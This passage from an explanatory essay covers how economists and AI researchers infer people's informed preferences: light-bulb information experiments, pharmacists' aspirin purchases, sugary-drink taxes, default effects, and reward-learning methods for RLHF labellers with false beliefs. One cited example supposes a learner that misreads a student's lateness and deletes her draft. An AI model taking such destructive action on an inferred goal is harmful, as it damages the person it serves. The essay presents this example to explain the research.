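Of the two courses, only the one with practice and feedback reduced the average gap, which was about 25% of the future payment in the control groups. By the usual standards, the courses were equally good, since both raised test scores and valuations of investments. Higher valuations look like progress because people tend to underestimate compound growth.

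Individual errors can persist even when the average valuation improves. Suppose two people both value the plain version of a payment at $15, but one values the investment version at $7 and the other at $15. If a video leads each of them to value the investment version $4 higher, the average rises from $11 to $15. But their errors go from $8 and $0 to $4 each, so the average error is still $4.

Two further groups in the first experiment help to show that something like this happened with the video alone. One group saw mainly the video's rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Albert Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. Their valuations rose almost as much as with the full video, but their test scores barely changed. The other group saw the instruction without the rhetoric. They learned about as much as people who saw the full video, but most of the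 effect on valuations disappeared. People had learned how to calculate interest without using that skill to value investments, so a good test score didn't guarantee a well-informed choice.

### Which facts to test, and when

The analyst should test whether the householder with the leaflet knows the facts that her information establishes and that connect her options to what she cares about. These are the price of the cover, what it pays after a flood, and the 30% chance of a flood. If she gets any of them wrong, he has reason to set her refusal aside.

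Adding more questions can make the test worse. The cover pays 300 a year on average, and someone who judges insurance by its average payout needs to know that. But a person who thinks only about whether she could afford to rebuild may not need to know it, so failing her on this question would wrongly discredit her choice. Other questions may matter to her but have no answer the analyst can check, such as how annoyed she would be to have paid for cover in a dry year.

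An analyst can check a chooser's understanding even when nobody knows the true probability. Bernheim imagines that Norma has just taken her first test in a physics class and would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. Money may be worth more or less to her if she fails, but the analyst can still ask what share of her science tests she has passed in the past three years. Suppose she says 70%, the records show 90%, and she would pay $80 once reminded of this. If he finds no other relevant fact she has wrong, he can rely on the $80. If she had turned down the security at $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10. However, he may have overlooked another fact that she misremembers.

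The timing of the questions matters because people can know a fact without thinking of it when they choose. The pedestrian in London would have passed a written test on British traffic. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the posted prices included sales tax, which suggests that they otherwise overlooked it. Yet the shoppers they surveyed leaving the store knew about the tax. Bernheim argues that we can't call their purchases mistakes without evidence that they didn't have the tax in mind as they shopped.

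Asking at the moment of choice avoids this problem but can change the choice. In the ticket experiments, 11% of people who filled in the tables first chose the smaller risk-free amount, compared with 24% of those who filled them in later. An analyst who wants reliable choices should therefore ask first. If he wants to know how people choose unprompted, he can ask a random half of them before they choose and the rest afterwards, then compare the two groups.

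After a choice, the chooser's own account can help show whether she understood the options. If the householder says after a flood that she would have bought the cover had she remembered the 30% in the leaflet, she has linked her refusal to a particular misunderstanding. If she says only that she wishes she had bought it, this may just be hindsight.

Suppose instead that she gets all three facts right and still declines. Money may be worth less to her after a flood, or she may have failed to combine the figures, like the participants who wrote down two amounts and chose the smaller. The analyst could redescribe the policy as leaving her 800 better off in 30 years out of 100 and 200 worse off in the other 70. If she now buys it, he has reason to doubt her earlier refusal, even though she passed the test.

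## Observing informed choosers

An analyst can observe what informed people choose instead of calculating what the householder would choose if she knew the odds. He could tell her the odds and see whether she buys the cover, or find out what hydrologists on her street have bought. Economists have used both approaches to study ordinary shopping, where they can observe thousands of decisions and the stakes are small enough for experiments.

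### Telling people what a light bulb costs

A 2007 US law set efficiency standards that banned traditional incandescent light bulbs. The main alternative at the time, the compact fluorescent bulb, lasted about eight times as long, used a quarter of the electricity, and saved a household about $5 a year. Yet in 2010 fluorescent bulbs filled only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Buyers may have disliked the bulbs because they contain mercury and warm up slowly, or may have overlooked the savings.

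*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports an online experiment with 1,533 people from a nationally representative panel. Each participant had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Most chose between them at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. The experimenters picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out, so every choice could cost real money.

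The treatment group saw a screen showing that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents, mostly for electricity, and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

Before seeing this information, people would pay $2.90 more, on average, for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. The cost information raised that premium by $2.30. When both packages cost $4, 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The other 23% still chose incandescents after reading that they would cost $40 more in the long run.

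### What a ban would do

A subsidy or a ban helps people who would otherwise choose incandescent bulbs by mistake, and harms those who have good reason to prefer them. Allcott and Taubinsky measured people's mistakes by how much information changed their valuations. They then calculated the effect of each policy on the people whose choices it would change.

For example, a $1 subsidy would lead people to choose the fluorescent bulb if they initially valued it at about 50 cents less than the incandescents. Among people with similar initial valuations, the information raised the amount they would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.11 on average. On this reasoning, the bulb is worth $1.61 more to them than the incandescents, so the subsidy leads them to a better choice. The table repeats the calculation for people who would need a larger subsidy to switch.

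| Who switches to the fluorescent bulb | Its initial value to them, compared with incandescents | Average rise after information | Share of packages | Effect on welfare, per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People won over by a $1 subsidy | −$0.50 | $2.11 | 12.6% | +$0.20 |
| People won over when the subsidy rises from $3 to $4 | −$3.50 | $1.77 | 3.0% | −$0.05 |
| People who switch only under a ban | −$15.00 | $1.77 | 4.3% | −$0.57 |

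The best subsidy is about $3, which raises welfare by 26 cents per package sold. A ban lowers it by 44 cents. Most of that loss falls on the 4.3% in the last row, who chose incandescents even when the fluorescent bulb was free and the incandescents cost $10. Their choices don't show how strong their preference was, so Allcott and Taubinsky used $15, the median answer when they asked people who had never switched what price difference would change their minds. With $12 instead, the loss from a ban is 34 cents, and with $20 it is 60 cents.

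These figures are relevant to the argument that the ban protected buyers from their own ignorance or inattention. They leave out pollution, so they don't settle whether the ban was a good policy overall.

### Whether the information corrected only mistakes

The calculation treats the change in a person's valuation as the size of her mistake. This is correct if the information is a *pure nudge*, which informs people fully, draws their attention to the costs, and does nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call the pure-nudge assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach and regard it only as a useful approximation.

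The information has to be true for the person who receives it. The $40 saving was accurate for typical electricity prices and a bulb that lasted its rated lifetime. Someone who often breaks bulbs would save less, so she would overvalue the fluorescent bulb if she believed the figure applied to her.

She also has to understand the information. After the cost screen, a quiz asked how much more the incandescents would cost over eight years. At first, 64% of people answered correctly, and 89% did after a second try and then being told the answer. But when a later survey asked about the savings on electricity, only about 30% gave a figure that matched the screen. The information had raised these people's valuations 34% more than it raised those of the whole group. If everyone's mistake were that much larger, the ban would still lose 22 cents per package.

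Incomplete information may replace one mistake with another, so some participants also read about mercury and slow warm-up. Their valuations rose almost as much as those of people who read only about costs. The loss from the ban, calculated from their results, is 48 cents.

Some errors may persist even when people have all the facts. For example, people may neglect savings that arrive in many small amounts, even after seeing the total. A surprisingly large number of informed participants valued the two packages about equally, which would be unlikely if they had all counted a saving of $40. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that the excess over the expected number was 38% of informed participants. If this excess group was still undervaluing the fluorescent bulb, a rough calculation suggests that the ban would *raise* welfare by $1.22 per package. However, they may have expected to break or throw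 away the bulb early, in which case they made no mistake. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it supports a conclusion about ignorance and inattention but not about every error buyers might make.

Participants may also have changed their choices to please the experimenters. If so, people who read only about the fluorescent bulb's advantages should have responded more than those who also read about its drawbacks, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants disagreed about the study's purpose, which makes it less likely that they were all trying to give the same desired answer.

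Finally, the information has to leave tastes alone, which is easier to believe of electricity costs than of photographs of floods.

Even if all these conditions hold, the experiment doesn't show what people believed beforehand. The cost screen raised the median estimate of the savings, but its effect on the average estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some people may have known about the savings but not thought of them when choosing. The screen corrects both ignorance and inattention, so an analyst who only wants the informed choice doesn't need to tell them apart.

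### The same information in a shop

Allcott and Taubinsky also tested cost information on shoppers in four branches of a home improvement chain. Of the 1,561 people they approached, 1,087 completed a short survey. Half then saw the energy costs of each kind of bulb, based on how many hours a day they expected to use it, and discussed the figures with a research assistant. Everyone received a discount coupon, which let the researchers match survey responses to purchases.

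The information raised the share of buyers who chose fluorescent bulbs by only 0.4 percentage points, and the data make a rise of more than 5.8 points unlikely. An extra 20% discount on fluorescent bulbs raised the share by about 10 points, so these shoppers hadn't already made up their minds. They may have learned the costs from displays in the aisle anyway, or forgotten the figures when faced with hundreds of packages.

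Informing shoppers may barely change sales even if many of them were mistaken. Suppose one shopper undervalues fluorescent bulbs and another overvalues them. Correct information could make them swap purchases, which would leave both better off but sales unchanged. In the online experiment, information affected sales near market prices about as much as a 94-cent discount, but it raised the valuations of the people concerned by $2.11 on average. Measuring their mistakes by sales alone would therefore underestimate them by more than half. Avoiding this error requires knowing how each person's valuation changed, which is much easier to measure online than in a shop.

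### What pharmacists buy

Some people have already learned the relevant facts at work. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) used such people's purchases to study why shoppers pay extra for well-known brands. At the time, the website of the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of CVS's own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. Shoppers who chose Bayer may have wrongly thought it worked better, or may have valued its packaging or the comfort of a familiar name.

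Bronnenberg and colleagues matched household purchases from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache pills, but only 9% of those bought by households whose main shopper was a pharmacist. Even that 9% may overstate pharmacists' preference for national brands, because someone else in the household may have done the shopping or the shop may have run out of its own brand. Pharmacists who lived alone bought national brands only 5% of the time.

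The surveys also asked people to name the active ingredients of five national brands. Compared with similar shoppers who knew none, those who knew all five were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand. People who want to save money may read labels more carefully, so this difference alone doesn't show that knowledge changed what they bought. But people rarely choose an occupation to save money on medicine, so Bronnenberg and colleagues also compared occupations. After they accounted for income and other traits, pharmacists and physicians were 15 points more likely than people outside health care to buy the shop's own brand.

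The analyst needs to know how much the brand is worth to an informed buyer to calculate the welfare gain from a difference in purchases. Suppose Bayer costs $4.30 more than the shop's aspirin. A shopper thinks it is worth $5 more, but with better information she would value it at only $1 more, for its packaging. If she switches, she saves $4.30 and gives up $1 of value, so she gains $3.30. When pharmacists refuse to pay the extra $4.30, the analyst learns only that the brand is worth less than $4.30 to them. To learn that it is worth $1, the analyst would have to find the price difference at which they switch.

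Bronnenberg and colleagues used a model of shoppers' preferences and firms' pricing to estimate what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do. If prices stayed the same, shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4% of what they spend on these products. The national brands would lose half their profits.

### Whether shoppers share the experts' tastes

The estimates depend on the assumption that experts and other shoppers with the same measured traits would value the brand equally if they were equally informed. Bronnenberg and colleagues defend it in several ways:

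- They compared people who bought the same kind of product from the same chain, in the same market and quarter, so that prices and displays would be similar.
- They accounted for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership.
- They checked people who weren't currently working, who would be less likely to get free samples or staff discounts. Former pharmacists and physicians still bought far more of the shops' own brands than other people did.
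- They found that health workers and other shoppers made similar choices between features anyone can see, such as tablets and gelcaps, which makes it more likely that they also have similar tastes in features nobody measured.

They also looked at shoppers who knew all five ingredients and strongly agreed that shops' own brands were just as safe. Within this group, the difference between pharmacists or physicians and people outside health care fell from 15 points to 3, which is not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the experts chose differently because of what they knew. The evidence is not conclusive, because anyone who strongly agrees that the cheaper shops' own brands are just as safe has little reason to buy the expensive ones, whatever their job.

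Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household, and the difference was still 12 percentage points after accounting for other traits. Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand versions of these products, so their choice of headache pills probably doesn't reflect a general taste for saving money.

The evidence for chefs is less clear, because they were also 11 points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache pills. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of what chefs know about brands carries over to medicine. But chefs may also care more about saving money than shoppers with the same measured traits. If so, some of the 12-point difference for salt and sugar reflects their preferences, and other shoppers wouldn't necessarily benefit from copying them.

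Bronnenberg and colleagues argue that any remaining differences in taste probably make their estimate of shoppers' mistakes too low. Physicians presumably care at least as much as other people about good medicine, so if national brands were better, physicians would have more reason to buy them. This argument is persuasive about the quality of the pills but not about reassurance, because a nervous shopper may value a familiar box in a way that a pharmacist doesn't.

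The brand may even relieve pain better because she believes it will. Suppose this placebo effect is worth $6 to her. She then gains $1.70 by paying the extra $4.30 for Bayer, and if a pharmacist convinces her that the pills are identical, she loses the placebo effect. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method would wrongly count her purchase as a mistake. The pharmacist's information changes what the product does for her as well as what she believes about it.

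### Dietitians and sugary drinks

*Regressive Sin Taxes*, a 2019 paper by Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky, applied the same idea to soft drinks. They matched households' purchases with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control, and treated dietitians and nutritionists as well informed. They estimated that if everyone had these experts' knowledge and perfect self-control, the average American household would consume 31–37% fewer sugary drinks.

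An analyst can turn such a figure into a tax by finding the price rise that would have the same effect. Suppose better knowledge and self-control would cut purchases by 30%, and so would a price rise of one cent per ounce. People then buy as though they undervalued the harm from each ounce by about one cent, and a tax of that size would roughly offset the mistake. The paper's full calculation also includes the costs of treating illness and how a tax would affect people on different incomes. It puts the best nationwide tax at 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce.

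Dietitians may drink less soda because they care more about their health, which may also be why they became dietitians. If so, comparing them with other people would overstate other people's mistakes. If physicians care more about quality than other shoppers do, comparing the two groups would understate shoppers' mistakes. The researchers therefore asked people how much they liked sugary drinks and how much they cared about their health, and compared people who gave similar answers. This accounts for differences in preferences only as far as the answers capture them. Years of studying nutrition may also have reduced dietitians' liking for sweet drinks, and the researchers can't use the survey to separate that effect from the effect of what dietitians know.

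The estimate also depends on self-control, which the survey measured partly by asking whether people drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Someone who says yes may be describing a temptation she would like to resist, or repeating what she thinks a sensible person would say. An analyst who wants to correct only false beliefs should use the part of the estimate that comes from nutrition knowledge.

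### People who choose the same way in every frame

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck rely on a different group, *consistent choosers*, who would make the same choice in every frame. Goldin and Reck assume that this choice reveals what consistent choosers prefer. The analyst can then ask whether people swayed by the frame have similar preferences.

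Suppose an insurer randomly divides homeowners into two groups. Those in one group get flood cover only if they ask for it, and 35% do. Those in the other get it unless they refuse, and 75% keep it. Nobody faces both defaults, so the insurer can't tell which homeowners are consistent choosers, who would choose the same way under either. But if everyone who would ask for cover would also keep it when it is the default, 35% of homeowners would have cover under either default and 25% would go without it under either. The other 40% go along with the default. Among consistent choosers, then, 35 out of 60, or 58%, want the cover. The share among all homeowners could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, depending on what the other 40% prefer.

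To narrow that range, the analyst has to assume something about the people whose choices depend on the default. Suppose half the homeowners live by the river and half on a hill.

| | By the river | On the hill |
|---|---|---|
| Have cover if they must ask for it | 60% | 10% |
| Have cover unless they refuse it | 80% | 70% |
| Consistent choosers | 80% | 40% |
| Consistent choosers who want cover | 60 of 80, or 75% | 10 of 40, or 25% |

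The 58% figure gives too much weight to people by the river, because they are more often consistent. If people swayed by the default have the same preferences as their consistent neighbours, 75% of riverside homeowners and 25% of those on the hill want the cover, or 50% overall. As with the pharmacists, the analyst has to assume that people with the same measured traits share tastes. He can't check this directly for people whose choices depend on the default.

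Consistent choosers can also be uninformed. The householder with the unread leaflet would count as a consistent chooser who doesn't want the cover if the analyst saw only her responses to the two letters. Goldin and Reck's approach is therefore better suited to people who go along with a default than to people who have the same false belief in every frame.

### Paying people to find out

All these studies require people who are already informed or willing to listen. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, consider what the analyst can do when learning takes effort and people don't think it's worth the trouble. Their example is a company that wants to forecast demand for a new AI model before customers have tried it.

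The classic way to measure what people would pay is another version of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's procedure. Each person names the most she would pay for a product, a computer picks a random price, and she buys at that price if it is below the amount she named. She does best by naming what she thinks the product is worth to her, but she may not have a good reason to find out what it is worth.

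Suppose a new app will turn out to be worth either $20 to everyone or nothing to anyone, with equal chances. Testing it takes an hour, which people would pay $5 to avoid. Each person names the most she would pay, the computer picks a random price between $0 and $20, and she buys the app if the price is no higher than the amount she named. Someone who doesn't test the app names $10 and gains $2.50 on average. Testing it first would raise her average gain to $5, but the extra $2.50 is less than the $5 she would pay to avoid the test. Everyone therefore names $10, and the company couldn't learn whether the app is worth $20 or nothing even by asking a million people.

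Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each person, before naming her own price, predicts the average price that everyone will name and gets a bonus for accuracy. Suppose the bonus shrinks by 10 cents times the square of her error in dollars. If the others test the app, they will all name $20 or all name $0, so if she skips the test and guesses $10, she will lose $10 of the bonus. If she tests the app, she can predict the average exactly and decide better whether to buy. The test is now worth $12.50 to her, so she spends the hour on it.

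More generally, the bet gives people a reason to keep learning as long as knowing their own value would help them predict what others will report. Once it would no longer help, the remaining errors are uncorrelated across people, so they cancel out in a large enough sample.

But if nobody else tests the app, the average will be $10, and she can predict that without testing it herself. So everyone could still stay uninformed despite the bet. Camara and colleagues prove that with large enough bonuses and samples, their procedure recovers the true average value if people settle on a favourable outcome. In any other stable outcome, the estimate is at least as good as the one the analyst could have made from people's initial beliefs, which is $10 in this example.

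They also prove that no procedure can offer even the weaker guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. Suppose instead that the app will be worth $20 to half the people and nothing to the other half, and nobody knows which half they are in. The average is $10 either way, so people can predict it without testing the app, and again they all name $10. The average is right, but the company would conclude that nobody would pay $12, when half of them would if they knew which half they were in.

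In the same example, the average is right even though every individual answer is wrong by $10, so this method can't correct a particular person's choice.

A third theorem applies the idea to votes between two options. Camara and colleagues propose, for example, that members of a citizens' assembly predict the margin of victory before they vote and earn money for accuracy. If a member expects others' interests to resemble hers, finding out which option would serve her helps her predict the margin. In favourable outcomes, the procedure chooses the option with the greatest total value, and in other outcomes it does no worse than choosing by people's initial beliefs. The simple version, in which the majority wins and nobody pays for votes, needs strong extra assumptions.

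All three results assume that the organiser has an unlimited budget and that each person can learn her own value at some finite cost. They also assume a *common prior*, meaning that everyone gives the same probabilities to the possible states of the world before learning anything privately. That makes the weaker guarantee less reassuring when people's initial beliefs are false. If everyone on a floodplain starts from an old map that puts the chance of a flood at 10%, an estimate as good as their initial beliefs can be as wrong as the map.

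### Choosing between the two approaches

An analyst can usually either inform people or use the choices of people who are already informed. The two approaches require different resources and tend to fail in different ways.

| | Informing people | Using experts' choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Main cost** | Preparing the information and paying for real choices | Matching purchase records with a survey of knowledge or occupation |
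| **Reach** | Facts that people can learn in a few minutes | Products that enough experts also buy |
| **Whose informed choice it shows** | The participant's own | That of an expert with similar measured traits |
| **Typical bias** | Finds too little error if people don't absorb the facts, and can find too much if they feel pressed to change | Finds too much or too little error, depending on how experts' tastes differ |

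Once researchers have purchase records, they can study many products at little extra cost, whereas running an experiment on each product would be far more expensive. Bronnenberg and colleagues extended their comparison to 50 kinds of health product and 241 kinds of food and drink. Pharmacists and physicians were about a quarter less likely than other people to buy national brands of health products. Chefs were only 2% less likely than other people to buy national brands of food and drink, which suggests that most shoppers who pay extra for branded food aren't making a mistake that a chef would avoid.

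Experts may also know things that are hard to explain on a label. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which telling shoppers that painkillers had similar active ingredients had no discernible effect on their choices. Pharmacists know the facts and which of them matter, and they may trust those facts more than shoppers do. An analyst who relied only on the label experiment might wrongly conclude that shoppers were already well informed.

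For flood insurance, informing people is probably better than observing experts. Few hydrologists live on any given floodplain, and those who do may have moved there because they mind floods less than other people. In that case, their choices would understate how much insurance is worth to other householders. Researchers can brief any householder and see what she chooses with her own tastes, although testing a briefing with real policies would cost much more than testing information about light bulbs.

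Neither approach guarantees that informed people choose well. Bernheim and colleagues group the light-bulb, pharmacist and sugary-drink studies with their own comprehension tables, which missed some clear errors. People who have understood the cost information on a screen or trained as pharmacists may make such errors too.

Informing everyone can also have different effects from informing one person. If all shoppers chose headache pills as pharmacists do, the manufacturers would change their prices. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (Bhattacharya and Makiranta, 2026) studies a case in which information can become out of date because people act on it. Applicants to Cambridge University usually apply through one of its colleges, and each extra application to a college lowers the other applicants' chances there.

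Suppose two colleges have 100 places each. One gets 500 applications and the other 250, so the chances of admission are 20% and 40%, but applicants think the chances are equal. An applicant who learns the true figures may do well to switch to the less popular college. If all applicants learn them and 125 switch, each college gets 375 applications and the chance is about 27% at both. The figures they learned are then wrong, and some of those who switched would have preferred to stay. Bhattacharya and Makiranta show that, in a simple version of their model, comparing choices across colleges with different true chances can reveal both applicants' preferences and how they misjudge the odds. To predict what applicants would choose if all were informed, the analyst still has to work out the new chances along with the new choices.

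## Learning beliefs and goals together in AI systems

Researchers can inform shoppers before they choose, or study well-informed buyers such as pharmacists, but an AI system that learns from people's everyday behaviour usually can't control who is choosing or what they know. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to build systems that infer what people believe while learning what they want.

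The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, finds the reward function that best explains a person's behavior. It generally assumes that the person knows how the world works and that any mistakes are random slips. An assistant using this method could therefore mistake the householder's refusal of flood cover for a lack of interest in money after a flood. Watching her for longer would make the assistant more confident in this wrong conclusion. One refusal could be a slip, but ten in a row would be very unlikely if she knew the odds and valued money equally with or without a flood.

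Guessing at the cause of a person's error can make the inferred preferences less accurate. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, as people tend to. But a learner that attributed her lateness to impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

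### Early methods

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that uses a person's route to calculate how likely different combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make mistakes are. Every combination within set limits starts out equally likely, and the program then gives more probability to those that would have led to the observed route. In one case, a man takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the area is closed. He may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or he may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route. The program assigned some probability to both explanations, and its top three explanations were also the three favoured by 40 people who explained the same walk.

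In another case, the man chose doughnuts on two trips out of three. The program assigned a 59% probability that he really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. That shows the program's inferences somewhat resemble an onlooker's, but onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues called for a better standard.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that people act almost perfectly given a mistaken idea of how the world responds to them. Their method first uses a person's actions in pursuit of known goals to infer what she believes about the effects of those actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer her goals elsewhere. The first step is close to Kőszegi and Rabin's advice to start where a person's tastes are clear. The method needs several known goals, because with only one, her actions could be explained by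 a belief that every action leads straight to it.

In a study by Reddy and colleagues, twelve people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, and played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When the system replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, players landed successfully much more often. Their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The players may still have understood the physics. The researchers note that people might know how something works but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. In a simulation, a method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' method, which uses known goals.

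Shah and colleagues tried to avoid specifying the error. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns goals into actions, assuming that she plans the same way in similar tasks. Any behaviour is consistent with any goal under some way of planning, so they also had to assume either that she was close to optimal or that they knew her goals in some tasks. Learning how she plans sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network calculated plans less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Better networks could reduce the inaccuracy, but the method would still need the assumptions.

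A person's false belief can even help an AI system learn her preferences, if the system models that belief correctly. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so the system can't infer her preference from her route. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

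All these methods need the person's way of acting to stay the same, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out. If a player gets used to the spacecraft halfway through, a method that assumes her beliefs are fixed would make wrong inferences from her actions.

### Three ways to score a clip

Many AI systems now learn from comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a person called a labeller looks at two pieces of behaviour, such as short clips of a robot, and says which she prefers. To learn her goals from her answers, the system needs an account of how she scores a clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three:

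- *Partial return* is the total reward within the clip.
- *Cumulative advantage* measures how good each action was compared with the best one available at that moment. The best action scores zero, and a worse one loses points for the reward it gives up in the long run.
- *Bootstrapped return* is the reward within the clip plus the reward she expects to follow it.

Suppose a labeller compares two clips of a robot that starts from the same point in both. In clip A, the robot earns a reward of 2 and stops at a door. The labeller thinks the door leads to 5 more, but there is nothing behind it. In clip B, the robot earns 4 and the task ends. She prefers A because she expects it to bring 7 in total.

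Suppose also that her choices are slightly random. She picks A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score of A}\,-\,\text{score of B})}}$$

With scores of 7 and 4, she picks A about 95% of the time. The table shows the scores the clips would get under each account, given her beliefs, and what a learner using that account would conclude from the 95%. Each learner knows there is nothing behind the door, and has already learned that B earns 4 and that everything in A before the door earns 2.

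| Account the learner uses | Score of A | Score of B | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 2 | 4 | Reaching the door must itself be worth 5 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −3 | Reaching the door must itself be worth 5 |
| Bootstrapped return | 7 | 4 | She expects 5 more after the door |

Partial return predicts that she will usually pick B, so a learner using it can explain her choices only by adding reward to something inside clip A. A learner using cumulative advantage accounts for her thinking ahead but assumes she knows the door leads nowhere, so it also has to place the missing 5 inside the clip. Either learner would send the robot to the door, where it would earn 2 instead of 4.

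The third learner treats the 5 as her expectation, not as part of her goal, so it can replace that expectation with what is behind the door. A is then worth 2 and B is still worth 4, so her informed preference is B. If she knew what was behind the door and chose with the same randomness, she would pick B about 88% of the time.

### The theorem and its conditions

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return can separate a person's goals from her beliefs even when the beliefs are badly wrong. The theorem has two conditions, which they call axioms:

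1. Her preferences between entire futures, including gambles over them, follow expected total reward. Some reward function $r$ must rank all these futures as she does.
2. She has a fixed picture of how the robot will behave and how the world will respond. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, with the clip itself included.

The picture in the second condition can be false, but in the future she imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on how the clip ended.

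Under these conditions, some reward function $r$ and some estimate of later reward $V$ reproduce all her preferences between clips. She prefers the clip with the higher

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $s_T$ is the state in which the clip ends. The second part of the theorem is that if any pair $(r,V)$ fits all her preferences between clips, then its $r$ ranks entire futures as she does. The learner can therefore stop at whichever pair it finds.

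The long-run condition keeps her beliefs out of the recovered goals. It implies that she imagines the same average reward per step after every clip. If we subtract this average from every reward, the total she expects after a clip becomes a finite number, which we can use as $V$. Her beliefs affect the average, but subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change how endless futures compare.

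In the door example, the condition holds if both clips eventually lead to the same resting state, such as the robot being switched off. It fails if she thinks one clip leads to permanent ruin and the other doesn't, because the difference between them would grow without limit and no finite $V$ could represent it. This gap matters because we would especially want to know whether someone's fears of irreversible harm were correct.

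### Where the learner gets the 5

The learner isn't given the labeller's expectation of 5, so it estimates both $V$ and the rewards from her choices. A single comparison between A and B can't separate $V$ from the rewards, because a labeller who wanted the robot to reach the door for its own sake would make the same choice. The learner also needs her comparisons of other clips.

Suppose clip C shows the robot walking up to the door, and clip D shows it already waiting there. Neither walking nor waiting matters to her. Both clips end at the door, so whatever she expects to find behind it adds the same amount to both scores. If reaching the door is worth 5 in itself, she will pick C about 99% of the time. If she only wants what she thinks is behind it, she will pick each clip about half the time.

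Once the learner knows that the clips themselves earn 2 and 4, it can work out the rest. A 95% preference for A means that its score is about 3 higher, so

$$(2 + V) - 4 = 3$$

and $V$ is 5, compared with nothing more after B.

The method needs clips C and D to start in different places. If every clip started from the same place away from the door, the learner could suppose that reaching the door has a reward of 5 and leaving it has a reward of −5, and none of her choices would contradict this. But choosing D over C doesn't let her put a robot at the door, just as the householder couldn't choose between a flood and a dry year. Like Karni and Schmeidler's method, this one gets its extra information from judgments about situations she isn't offered.

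The 5 also doesn't determine what probabilities she assigned. She might be sure of finding 5, or think there is an even chance of finding 10. The learner doesn't need to determine which to recover her tastes, because it can discard $V$ and use its own knowledge of the building to predict what will follow.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so overestimated the value of the other corners. Each compared random three-step clips. The learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices from each person, or 600 per square of the grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

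Learning was slower when expectations about the future influenced the choices more. It was faster when all the clips ended in the same place, because the expectations then cancelled out. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped-return account exactly, so the test shows that the method works if the account is right, but not that real people choose this way.

Real labellers may also change their expectations as they watch. Someone who sees a clip of the robot opening the door and finding an empty room will probably stop expecting 5, but the model keeps $V$ fixed. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are unsure how the world works and learn from each clip.

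### If people choose some other way

A learner can also infer the wrong goals if it is wrong about how labellers choose. Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations of actual and assumed ways of choosing would let a learner recover a person's goals from unlimited data. Where it affects the result, they assumed that the learner knows how the world works.

| How she really chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
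|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption. If she ignores the future, for example, the learner can set $V$ to zero. But it fails in the third row, where her false beliefs affect the score of every action, not just her view of how the clip ends. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through the left wall will score every step into it highly. The learner will infer that stepping into the wall is a goal, and the robot will keep pushing against it.

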